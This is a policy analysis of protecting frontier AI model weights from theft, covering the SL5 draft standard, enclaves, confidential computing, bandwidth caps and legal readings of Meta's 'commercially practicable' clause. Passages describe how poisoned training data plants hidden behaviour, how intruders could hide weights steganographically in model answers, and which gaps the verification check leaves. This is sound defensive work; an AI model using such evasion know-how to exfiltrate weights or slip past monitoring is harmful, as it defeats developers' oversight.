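A measure can pass some of these tests and fail others. Disconnecting Heron from every outside network, for example, takes only ordinary equipment and perhaps a few weeks, but customers could then no longer use it. A developer could construct a shielded and guarded building with today's methods, as governments have for decades, but would probably finish too late if it started planning only when Heron turned out to be dangerous. An AI chip that protects the secrets stored on it even from someone who takes it apart is possible in principle, but commercial chipmakers don't promise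 this protection.

Meta does not say which meaning it intends. The fourth would excuse the most, and Meta comes close to using it when it argues that strict access limits are incompatible with active development. But lost sales and slower research are commercial costs. If they made a measure technically infeasible, the words "commercially practicable" would add little to the clause. The third meaning is therefore the broadest that fits the clause well.

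### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit set up in March 2025, is trying to work out what protection against the best-resourced states would require. It published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. The acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though not all of them necessarily endorse the whole text.

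The Task Force wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. In *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk, Thiergart (2025) said the goal was to get there within three years, so the date has slipped little, if at all. The draft covers only measures that take a long time to prepare, and it adds them to an existing US government catalogue of security controls.

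Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access. The network they describe has no connection to the outside world and offers no public service, so their draft does not explain how a developer could sell access to Heron at that level of security.

There may be no adequate way to meet one requirement, which is that developers screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, such as training examples that plant a secret behaviour. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and that it is uncertain whether research will produce better ones. In the meantime, they would have developers keep new data in a separate area until it passes the available checks.

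### Weight enclaves, signed code and two-person approval

A weight enclave is an isolated part of the network that holds the weights and only the software that must touch them. Training, fine-tuning and running Heron would all happen inside it. An engineer who wanted to try out a new training method would go through these steps:

1. She writes the program outside the enclave.
2. Colleagues test and review it. The company then signs it, which means attaching a code computed from the program and a secret key. If anyone changes the program afterwards, the signature no longer matches.
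3. The chips in the enclave check the signature and run only signed programs.
4. The program works on Heron's weights inside the enclave and sends out the results over a connection with limited bandwidth.

She can do most of her job this way without being able to copy the weights. But the draft forbids writing and running code interactively inside an enclave, so a mistake she could otherwise fix in ten minutes may have to wait for another review. To reduce the delay, Thiergart and colleagues allow quick experiments, including those that AI models write, on confined machines elsewhere in the network.

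Companies have long restricted computers to approved programs. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was doing this on employees' devices, as one of more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Restricting AI chips to approved operations is harder, because an intruder might combine several approved operations, each harmless by itself, to leak data. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. In one research design, Ascend-CC, the chip checks that operations run in an approved order. A developer could instead merge many small operations into larger blocks and verify each block as a whole. This would not require the chip maker's help, but it would complicate the software.

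A signature also proves only that someone approved the program. If the reviewers miss a hidden function that copies weights, the chips will still run the program.

Two-person approval limits what a single dishonest employee can do. Before anyone can move a copy of Heron, for example, two authorised people have to agree, and the system can enforce this by giving each of them half of a cryptographic key. If one employee in a hundred would take a bribe, and employees decide independently, both members of a random pair would take one only once in 10,000 times. In practice the risk may be higher, because a dishonest employee can look for a willing partner or a colleague who approves requests without reading them. Rotating the pairs makes collusion harder. Anthropic already requires two people to authorise access to weights, so a developer would find it hard to argue that this control is infeasible.

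The draft is most disruptive for companies that train one model across several data centres. Each enclave must be in a single building, and no two enclaves may have a direct network connection. Data too large for the bandwidth cap must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could, for example, exchange updates by courier once a day, but they accept that training across sites may be infeasible. They would reconsider the rule if someone showed that long-distance connections are safe against attacks by states. For the links they allow between buildings, they require two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

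### Staff vetting and secured buildings

Under the draft, every position gets one of five sensitivity levels. All employees fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government security clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and people who know them. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the secured areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

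A private company doing all of this can use only information it can lawfully obtain. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough to find a foreign intelligence service's recruit, and they leave open whether the government would have to help. They also don't know how to screen foreign employees to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring states such as California and Illinois would allow. A developer may therefore be able to vet employees at this level only with the government's help. A company that has never asked for that help has a weak case for calling the measure infeasible.

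The draft's building requirements draw on the US rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell, normally without windows. People enter through a small chamber whose two doors can't be open at the same time. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. Shielding keeps in the faint radio signals that computers emit, which a capable state could use to reconstruct what the computers are processing. The racks that hold Heron would need their own shielding, strong enough to weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion.

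Builders know how to construct such rooms, but a data centre for training AI models is a much larger project and needs enormous amounts of power and cooling. Thiergart and colleagues think the rules may need a new version for AI data centres. They have not settled how much shielding the racks need or whether separate secured sites may share power and cooling. It is also unclear how much assurance an approval would give, since the developer's own head of security would certify the building.

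### Confidential computing on AI chips

A developer can keep Heron's weights encrypted in storage, but the chips have to decrypt them to calculate with them. Normally, an administrator or an intruder who controls the machine can read the weights at that point. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this. The processor sets up a protected area of memory and encrypts it with keys that the machine's operating system never receives, and the protected area extends to the AI chip. In a step called attestation, the developer asks the hardware for a signed report on which software has started, and sends the key to Heron's weights only if the report matches what it expects.

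Chips with confidential computing are on sale, and the slowdown it causes can be small. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips by running models with the protection on and off and changing nothing else. Answering requests was about 1–3% slower with well-configured software, but could be 30–40% slower with the software as shipped. Training was 10–13% slower.

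The extra time came from encrypting the commands that the processor sends to the AI chip and the data that the chips send each other; the calculations themselves took no longer. Each command took about 12 millionths of a second longer, and generating one token can require more than a hundred commands. In a synthetic test, the protected version took 2.4 times as long as the unprotected one, but it was only 4% slower when Asad and Grunseid bundled all the commands for a token into one package. Training benefits less from such techniques because the chips constantly exchange large amounts of data.

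*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger slowdown on an older Nvidia chip. Output fell by about 15% for one model and 17.5% for a larger one. The paper reports these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed. It recommends planning for 15–25% extra capacity. A developer could therefore run Heron this way today and still serve customers, though the slowdown would depend a good deal on how well its engineers tune the software.

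Both studies measured speed and assumed the protection works. Researchers have broken it several times on the processors it depends on. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 in which someone with access to the machine inserts a device between the processor and its memory to extract secrets. Both attacks exploit the way current processors encrypt memory, so a real fix requires new hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on one generation of AMD's server processors. The attack extracts a secret that the attestation reports depend on.

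Chip makers do not claim to stop physical attacks. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, the design assumes that whoever houses the machine will not tamper with the hardware. If Heron runs in a rented data centre, its developer still has to trust the centre's guards and technicians. A well-guarded building makes the 2025 attacks much harder, so confidential computing and physical security work best together. Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it has flaws, a limit similar to that of signed code.

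The SL5 draft calls for more protection than these products offer. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, part of the protection depends on the processor next to the AI chip, so compromising that processor may expose the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to block access from the rest of the machine without relying on any outside component, and to resist tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data. They list whether such chips will be available by the target date as an open question.

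Even the existing technology is far from universally used. The industry and government leaders consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked deploying confidential computing as the fourth most important task in AI security, and developing a tamper-proof hardware module for weights as the eighth. The agenda also warns that integration, staffing and cost can delay measures that already work.

### Bandwidth caps

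Intruders who get past all of these controls still have to move a very large file. A bandwidth cap physically limits how much data can leave the enclave per second. It works even if nobody has noticed the intruders, and they can't raise the cap with a stolen password. The transfer time is the file size in bits divided by the connection speed. At one byte (eight bits) per weight, a model with one trillion weights is 8 trillion bits, and Heron is 12.8 trillion.

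| Outbound limit | One trillion weights | Heron (1.6 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 16 megabits per second | 6 days | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 148 days |

With a cap of one megabit per second, the developer has months to discover the theft. But the cap also applies to the answers customers receive, so it can't be lower than the traffic the developer wants to sell. Each token can be encoded in 16 bits, which is enough to distinguish about 65,000 tokens, roughly the size of a model's vocabulary. A service that sends out a million tokens a second therefore needs 16 megabits per second, and a connection of that size could carry a trillion weights out in about six days.

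Six days is close to the worst case, because the thieves would need the whole connection and customers would notice if their answers stopped. If the thieves could use only 1% of the traffic, such as through accounts of their own, they would need about a year and seven months. They could shorten the time by storing each weight less precisely; at half a byte per weight, the file would be half as large. They could also take different parts of the model from several sites at once. If ten enclaves hold copies of Heron and each has its own cap of one megabit, the 148 days shrink to 15, so the developer has to set the caps for all copies together.

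A developer can also reduce the traffic that has to leave the enclave. Many models generate long reasoning text before answering, and the enclave can delete this text before it sends the reply. If reasoning makes up nine tenths of Heron's output, a cap of 1.6 megabits is enough for the same service. Researchers can process results inside the enclave and send out only the summary.

Anthropic introduced preliminary bandwidth controls in May 2025. At first, they mainly helped its security systems detect unusually large outflows of data and block suspicious traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until thieves would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone caught them. It also found that setting limits forced it to learn which data was leaving its systems and why, which is probably much of the work of controlling bandwidth. The SL5 draft calls for a hard physical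 cap but gives no number, because the right one depends on the attacker and the model's size.

### Checking answers by recomputing them

A cap limits how much data leaves the enclave, but not what that data contains. An intruder who controls the servers running Heron could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, for example by choosing between synonyms according to a secret code. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this.

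The method relies on the fact that a model's answers are almost reproducible. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and one is picked using a random number generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the model, the question and the seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same answer. Small rounding differences between runs sometimes change which token is picked, but at most positions only one token is plausible.

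A gateway outside the intruder's control records every question, answer and random seed. A separate verification server runs a trusted copy of the model on a random sample of these records. It can process a finished answer in a single pass, whereas generating one takes several times as much compute. For each token, the verification server estimates how likely an uncompromised server was to choose it, and it flags unlikely tokens for the security team.

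To avoid detection, the intruder can use only tokens that the check would accept. If the check would accept n tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ n bits. That is one bit for two tokens and zero bits for one, compared with about 16 bits if the intruder could choose from the whole vocabulary.

Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, the share of traffic that could carry hidden data fell below 0.5%, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. The same reduction at the service with a million tokens a second would cut the bandwidth available to a thief from 16 megabits to 80 kilobits per second. Stealing a trillion weights would then take more than three years, and stealing Heron about five, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

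The developer can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The intruder must not be able to predict which answers will be checked, or she could hide the data in the others.

False alarms may be a bigger problem. Rinberg and colleagues give the rate as 0.01% of tokens in one place but apparently as 1% in another. If Heron's developer checked all million tokens a second, it would get 100 false flags a second at the lower rate and 10,000 at the higher one. Nobody could investigate these individually, so the security team would have to look for patterns, such as one account or machine with far more flags than the rest. Rinberg and colleagues leave the choice of pattern to the developer because it depends on how the thief spreads the data.

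The results may also be worse for a model like Heron, which is more than 50 times as large as the largest one tested. A busy commercial service has more rounding differences, and an intruder could use each one to hide data in the model's answers. When OpenAI's 4o-mini received the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, its answers branched at about 5% of the points in the text. A small Llama model run locally branched at only 0.2%. Some common techniques for speeding up models would add uncertainty unless the verification server reproduced them.

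The method also assumes that an intruder who controls the main servers does not control the logs, the seeds or the verification server. This is plausible if different staff run the verification server on separate, simpler machines, but the developer has to build that separation first. The method doesn't cover signals outside the text, such as small delays between answers. It also doesn't stop distillation, because unaltered model outputs pass every check.

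By itself, the check only detects a theft, and a thief who took a small part of Heron from each of thousands of servers might finish before anybody reacted. The developer could hold back each answer until it passed the check, but this would slow replies. The code is public and the method requires no new chips, so a developer could start a trial on its own models now.

### Lead times

The controls differ most in how long they take to prepare. The table's "Ready within six months?" column gives rough estimates for a developer that has done nothing in advance.

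| Control | Can a developer get it today? | Ready within six months? | Can research and customer service continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with no outside connection | Yes | Possibly, if the machines are already in one place | Research more slowly, customer service not at all |
| Bandwidth cap | Yes | Probably | Yes, but customer traffic limits how low it can go |
| Two-person approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
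| Checking answers | As research code | A trial version | Yes |
| Vetting against foreign intelligence services | Only in part without government help | Unlikely | Yes, with slower hiring |
| Confidential computing | Yes | Probably | Yes, somewhat more slowly |
| Chips that also resist physical attack | No | No | Probably |
| Shielded data centre | Yes, to order | No | Yes, with more inconvenience for staff |

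Chips are the clearest case. Makers have to include security features in the design before production starts, and the features take years to develop. A customer that asks for them once the chip is on sale can't get them in that generation.

Suppose tests in January show that Heron has reached its developer's highest threshold, and the company has neither a shielded data centre nor suitable chips. It can truthfully say that it can't get them this year, though it might have had both if it had started several years earlier. Because Meta's clause sets no date for feasibility, a developer that never prepares could always truthfully claim that the strongest protections, which take the longest to put in place, are infeasible.

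The Task Force proposes preparing the slow parts before anyone knows whether they will be necessary. A developer would build suitable sites and negotiate with chip makers now, so that it could activate the rest within six months. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme for the United States with a similar aim, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. A company that prepares early may pay for a building it never needs. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an overview by the newsletter multipliercg, security teams at AI companies want stronger protection but try not to slow development.

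Six months is also a long time to leave a dangerous model under weaker protection. Meanwhile, Heron's developer could take the model offline and let only a few people work on it. These steps are much quicker than building a data centre, so a developer that cannot yet reach SL5 still has a feasible way to make theft harder.

The target of 2028 or 2029 may be too late. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive said in January 2026 that AI might build its own successors within one or two years. OpenAI has already placed Astra at its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

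A fairer test of feasibility would be what the developer could have had in place if it had started when it first had good reason to expect such a model. For Meta, that was February 2025 at the latest, when it defined the critical threshold and promised to protect models that reached it. If Meta rated a model critical in December 2026, it would have had 22 months to prepare. It could reasonably say that it had too little time to get a new kind of chip, but not that it had too little time to install a bandwidth cap.

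## What "commercially practicable" means and whose costs count

Meta has had enough time to install a bandwidth cap, so cost is the only reason it could now have for refusing. Suppose Heron's security team proposes a package of protections that would cost the company $3.5 billion: $1 billion for equipment, building work and staff, and $2.5 billion in income lost because Heron goes on sale later. Whether the package is "commercially practicable" depends on what the company compares the $3.5 billion with.

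### Four possible limits on cost

The strictest reading for a rich developer is that a measure is practicable if the company can afford it. Meta reported a net profit of more than $62 billion for 2024, so the package would cost it about three weeks' profit. A start-up with $1 billion in the bank could not afford the package, so it would have no obligation, even if its model were just as dangerous.

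A measure could also count as practicable if the company still makes a profit after paying for it. The answer then depends on whose profit counts. Meta as a whole would stay highly profitable, but Heron might earn only $3 billion a year and so make a loss. A much stricter test would require the measure to save the company more in expected losses than it costs.

Some companies worry more about time than money, and might call a measure practicable only if they can adopt it and still keep pace with their rivals. A developer with a six-month lead could accept a three-month delay, but one that is level with its rivals could accept very little. The same measures could be practicable in March and impracticable in June, after a competitor has launched a better model.

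Finally, "commercially" could mean customary in the trade. Outsiders could check this fairly easily if developers described their security in more detail, but no company would have to adopt a new protection until others had. An American appeals court rejected custom as the test of reasonable care in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two barges had sunk in a storm, and the tugs towing them had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court still found the tugs' owner at fault because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device.

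"Practicable" normally means that something can be done, not that doing it is good for business. Meta did not use "commercially reasonable efforts", a phrase that often appears in American contracts and more clearly allows a company to consider its own interests. Meta's wording therefore best fits a duty to buy any protection it could pay for while remaining a viable business. But Meta has not ruled out the other readings, and the officers who apply the clause could pick the comparison that gives the answer they prefer.

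### What protection costs

The leading developers do not seem to publish what they spend on protecting weights, but there is more information about what Anthropic could spend, because it had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which comes to a profit of about $1.8 billion. Heron's package would cost nearly half a year of profit at that rate, but less than 3% of the money on hand. The share sale then raised another $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

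These sums overstate what Anthropic can freely spend, because it has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to Mowshowitz, and expects to need more. Still, a company that can make commitments this large would have trouble arguing that it cannot find $3.5 billion.

Skilled people may be scarcer than money. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. If 150 people were each paid $1 million a year (an invented figure), the total would be $150 million, less than one day of Anthropic's revenue. The work they no longer do is the larger loss. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports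 that those moving include several of the most senior people in charge of making the models more capable.

Strict security also slows the work of everyone who stays. Besides the code reviews and the limits on training across sites, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would restrict what people in the most sensitive posts may do after they leave, which could put off good applicants. Developers would also have to buy from lists of approved manufacturers, which could mean longer waits for equipment. The Task Force says it tried to account for competitive pressure and the need for speed, so these burdens remain after an effort to limit them.

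Delays can also reduce a company's sales. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has accepted "costly delays" to releases and internal use. In one case, Anthropic limited its employees' use of a new model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. In an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. ChatGPT came out in the meantime. He thought the decision had "real commercial consequences". This is plausible, but nobody can know how well an earlier Claude would have sold, and a company has reason to make its sacrifices sound large.

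Many useful measures cost much less than Heron's package. Constantin reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Most companies would consider such repairs part of normal business. The leaders consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a shared library of security guidance as the most cost-effective step, followed by specifications for realistic test attacks and plans for responding to incidents. None of these physically stops a thief from copying Heron. The same leaders put confidential computing and a tamper-proof module for weights among the most important steps, but those cost more. A developer that chooses only the most cost-effective measures may therefore leave out some of the protection it needs most.

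### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. According to the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than the company had at the time. It wanted the extra weeks mainly to improve the protection of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developer intends.

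Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had led to the decision. This distinguishes it from earlier pauses. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in July, and that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks.

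Some news reports, including Johnson's, do not distinguish Anthropic's training delay from its pause on general releases. The training delay is more relevant to Meta's clause because Anthropic gave up time partly to protect weights, and did so before the model existed.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, it would be giving up nearly half its lead.

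The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect on AI progress. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Lifland (2026) points out in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic's research and development continues during the delay. The group expects a larger effect from Anthropic's separate experiment of waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. If the company kept doing this throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later.

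*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates, using the group's model, that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Amodei and the forecasters may both be right, because he compares the delay with the gap between competitors, while they estimate when AI becomes dangerous. Neither figure measures the delay's cost in money. A customer who wants a better model in spring may switch to a rival even if overall AI progress has slowed by only three days. The forecasts also come from a model of events nobody has yet observed, and Lifland describes the results for waiting periods as highly uncertain.

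The six-week delay may also have cost Anthropic less than its length suggests. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, cited moving researchers from capabilities to safety as a further cost, and that reassignment would be harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

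Investors did not seem alarmed. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that investors liked the delay, because rumours of a breakthrough against encryption had circulated over the weekend and the shares had been trading for less than two weeks. But it does not fit the idea that a listed company must avoid any security delay because shareholders would punish it.

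The episode shows that at least one leading developer considered a six-week delay practicable while its competitors were a few months behind. If Heron's developer has similar finances and a similar lead, it cannot reasonably dismiss every measure that takes six weeks as impracticable. It could still argue that six months is too long, and some SL5 measures take years. Anthropic has said that it may extend its delay, so six weeks is a minimum for what it can bear.

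Companies' statements about what they can bear are unreliable. In October, Mowshowitz understood Anthropic's filing to mean that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced the training delay and the 14-day wait without waiting for other companies. Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI development altogether as "infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had reason to stress the limits of its caution in the filing, which was written for investors, and its sacrifices in the essay, which argued for new laws.

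### How courts have read similar words

Courts have long had to decide how high a cost must be to excuse a company from a duty. The following rules don't govern Meta's promise, but they show how strict or lenient similar wording can be.

**"Reasonably practicable" in Britain.** In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the side of an underground road had collapsed and killed a miner. The law required mine owners to make such roads secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that it could not be expected to prop up every road in its mines. Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to prevent it. The owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The Board lost because it had not shown this for the road that collapsed.

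Under this test, the employer must make the first judgement before any accident, and must prove its case in court if someone later challenges it. Cost can exceed the expected benefit to some extent without excusing the employer. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, mentions costs of 2 to 10 times the benefit for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk is. The guidance excludes a company's inability to pay from the calculation. The Board must weigh its costs against the risk to the miner, not against the compensation it might have to pay if he died.

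Under a 1970 US law, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits workers' exposure to harmful substances "to the extent feasible". In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v Donovan* (1981), cotton companies challenged OSHA's limit on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease. They argued that OSHA should have shown that the limit's benefits justified its costs. The Supreme Court disagreed. It took "feasible" to mean capable of being done, and held that OSHA did not have to weigh costs against benefits because Congress had already put workers' health above every other consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable.

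A federal appeals court explained in *United Steelworkers v Marshall* (1980), a case about lead, when cost makes a limit infeasible. OSHA has to estimate the cost and show that it is unlikely to threaten the existence or competitive structure of an industry. A limit can be feasible even if it is a heavy burden and drives some weaker companies out of business. OSHA can also require protections that companies have not yet fully developed, if it shows that the companies can reasonably be expected to develop them in time. It gave some lead smelters as long as ten years to comply.

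OSHA decides whether a limit is feasible, and courts check whether it had enough evidence. Because OSHA judges the industry as a whole, a company cannot avoid the limit by showing that it would lose money or fall behind its competitors. When OSHA enforces the limit, a company can still argue that the controls are impossible in its own plant.

**"Impracticable" in American sales law.** The wording closest to Meta's comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, whose rules on sales of goods nearly every US state has adopted. The Code excuses a seller from delivering on time, or at all, if an event that both sides had assumed would not happen has made delivery impracticable. Lawyers call this commercial impracticability. Under the Code's official comments, a higher cost excuses the seller only if it results from something unforeseen that changes the essential nature of what the seller must do.

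Courts rarely accept the excuse. In *Transatlantic Financing v United States* (1966), which applied the same idea to shipping, the closure of the Suez Canal had forced a ship carrying wheat from Texas to Iran to sail around Africa. The shipowner had to bear the extra cost, which was about 14% of the contract price. But in *Mineral Park Land Co. v Howard* (1916), a Californian court excused builders who had promised to take all the gravel they needed from one piece of land. Much of the gravel was under water, and extracting it would have cost ten or twelve times as much as usual.

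The seller first judges whether delivery has become impracticable, but if the buyer sues, a court decides. The seller must also promptly notify the buyer and fairly divide what it can still deliver among its customers. Meta has not promised to tell anyone when it relies on the qualifier. Meta also knew in 2025 that protecting a critical model would be expensive, so that expense would hardly count as unforeseen. The comparison is limited, however, because sales law excuses a seller from a promise whose extent is already fixed, whereas Meta made cost part of its promise from the start.

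### Heron's package under each standard

Suppose that thieves have a 10% chance of stealing Heron in the coming year without the package and a 4% chance with it. A theft would cost the developer $20 billion, mainly in lost sales. The total cost to everyone, including the developer, would be $200 billion. These figures are invented. For simplicity, assume that Heron will be obsolete after a year.

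expected saving = (chance of theft before − chance after) × loss from a theft

This is worth $1.2 billion to the developer (6% of $20 billion) and $12 billion to the world as a whole (6% of $200 billion). The package costs $3.5 billion, so the developer loses $2.3 billion, but the world as a whole gains $8.5 billion.

| Standard | Does Heron's developer owe the package? |
|---|---|
| The company can pay | Yes, if its finances resemble Anthropic's or Meta's |
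| The company still profits | Yes, if it would otherwise earn more than $3.5 billion that year |
| The measure pays for itself | No, since it saves the company only $1.2 billion |
| The company keeps pace with rivals | Only if its lead is longer than the delay |
| The measure is customary | Only if other developers already have it |
| Reasonably practicable (Britain) | Yes, since the cost is less than a third of the $12 billion saved |
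| Feasible (US workplaces) | Yes, if a regulator required it and the industry could survive the cost |
| Commercially impracticable (US sales law) | Yes, if the company had promised the package outright and could foresee the cost |

Even a perfect defence would not be worth $3.5 billion to the developer, because removing the 10% risk would save it only $2 billion. For society as a whole, the package would be worth buying if it cut the risk by just 1.75 percentage points.

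Under the British test, the developer might have to adopt the package even if only its own losses counted, because a cost of 2.9 times the $1.2 billion saving may not be grossly disproportionate. The margin also helps when nobody knows the true risk. If the package cut the chance of theft by only one percentage point, it would save $2 billion for everyone combined. It would then fail a plain comparison of costs and benefits, but the British test might still require it because the cost would be only 1.75 times the saving.

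The result also depends on the period over which costs and benefits are counted. If the same equipment could protect two later models with the same risks and values at no further cost, the developer would save an expected $3.6 billion over three years, just enough to cover the package's cost. A company that charges all its security spending to the current model will therefore reject some measures that are in its own long-term interest.

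If we count everyone's losses, we must also count everyone's costs. Some of the $2.5 billion in lost income would go to competitors, so that part is a loss to the developer but not to the world. But customers who have to wait for Heron lose whatever they would have gained by using it sooner, and that loss might be large if Heron could speed up medical research. The package would stop being worthwhile for the world only if customers' losses exceeded the income that moves to competitors by more than $8.5 billion.

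Making the developer pay for other people's losses is one way to make it count them. Amodei thinks AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they follow AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passage and agrees, but adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives do not align. Heron's package would pay for itself only if a theft cost the developer about $58 billion, so the developer would need to expect around $38 billion in damages on top of its own $20 billion loss.

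If courts made the developer pay for all of the remaining $180 billion, that would be more than enough. But the victims would have to find out that the harm came from a stolen copy of Heron, which an intelligence service would try to hide. If they could prove it in only one case in ten, the developer would expect to pay $18 billion, and the package would save it only about $2.3 billion. They would also have to show that the company had been careless. A very large claim could bankrupt a smaller developer before it had paid the victims in full.

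The public could pay instead. *AI Security Priorities* recommends public investment in measures that "individual companies cannot justify commercially". If the government paid Heron's missing $2.3 billion, people outside the company would avoid $10.8 billion in expected losses. As the paper discloses, some of its contributors work for a company that sells security services to AI developers and might benefit from such spending, but their reasoning holds in this example. However, the public would be paying a rich company to reduce a danger it created, and a developer that expected a subsidy might delay security measures until it received one.

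Executives may also see the smaller figure more often than the larger one. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. That is partly because a share prospectus exists to inform investors. A manager who used the same kind of analysis to choose Heron's protections would see the $20 billion but not the other $180 billion.

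Meta does not say whose losses its officers should count. "Commercially" suggests the company's own, though the officers are free to consider other people's. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta rates a model critical because of the catastrophic harm it could do to people outside the company. Counting only Meta's own losses when choosing protections would leave out that harm, which would be hard to defend.

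## What other developers promise about weight security

Meta limits its security promises to what is "commercially practicable". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead limit theirs by excluding certain thieves, comparing their own security with that of rivals, or leaving the strictest standard unwritten. Whether such a limit matters depends largely on what the developer has to do when its protection is not ready.

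### Effort and conditions

A promise of effort commits a developer to work on protecting its model, and the developer can keep that promise even if someone steals the model. With a condition for proceeding, the developer commits not to take a further step, such as training the model longer or releasing it, until a stated level of protection is in place.

Suppose Heron's security team reports that it cannot yet keep out a criminal syndicate. A developer that promised only to make an effort can continue work on Heron while the team works on the problem, but one that made security a condition of training or release must stop until the team has finished. A developer can always keep the conditional promise, because it can stop even when nobody knows how to build the protection.

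A condition that blocks only a model's release does little against theft, since thieves can take the model while it is still in training. A condition also achieves little if the developer can decide for itself, without giving evidence, that its protection is good enough.

Many frameworks combine promises of effort with conditions. In its 2026 framework, Meta promises to make an effort to control access to a critical model's weights, and sets a condition for developing the model further.

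The table compares the 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026); OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company has been revising since August 2026; and the 17 April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for the protections it applies to models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

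| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
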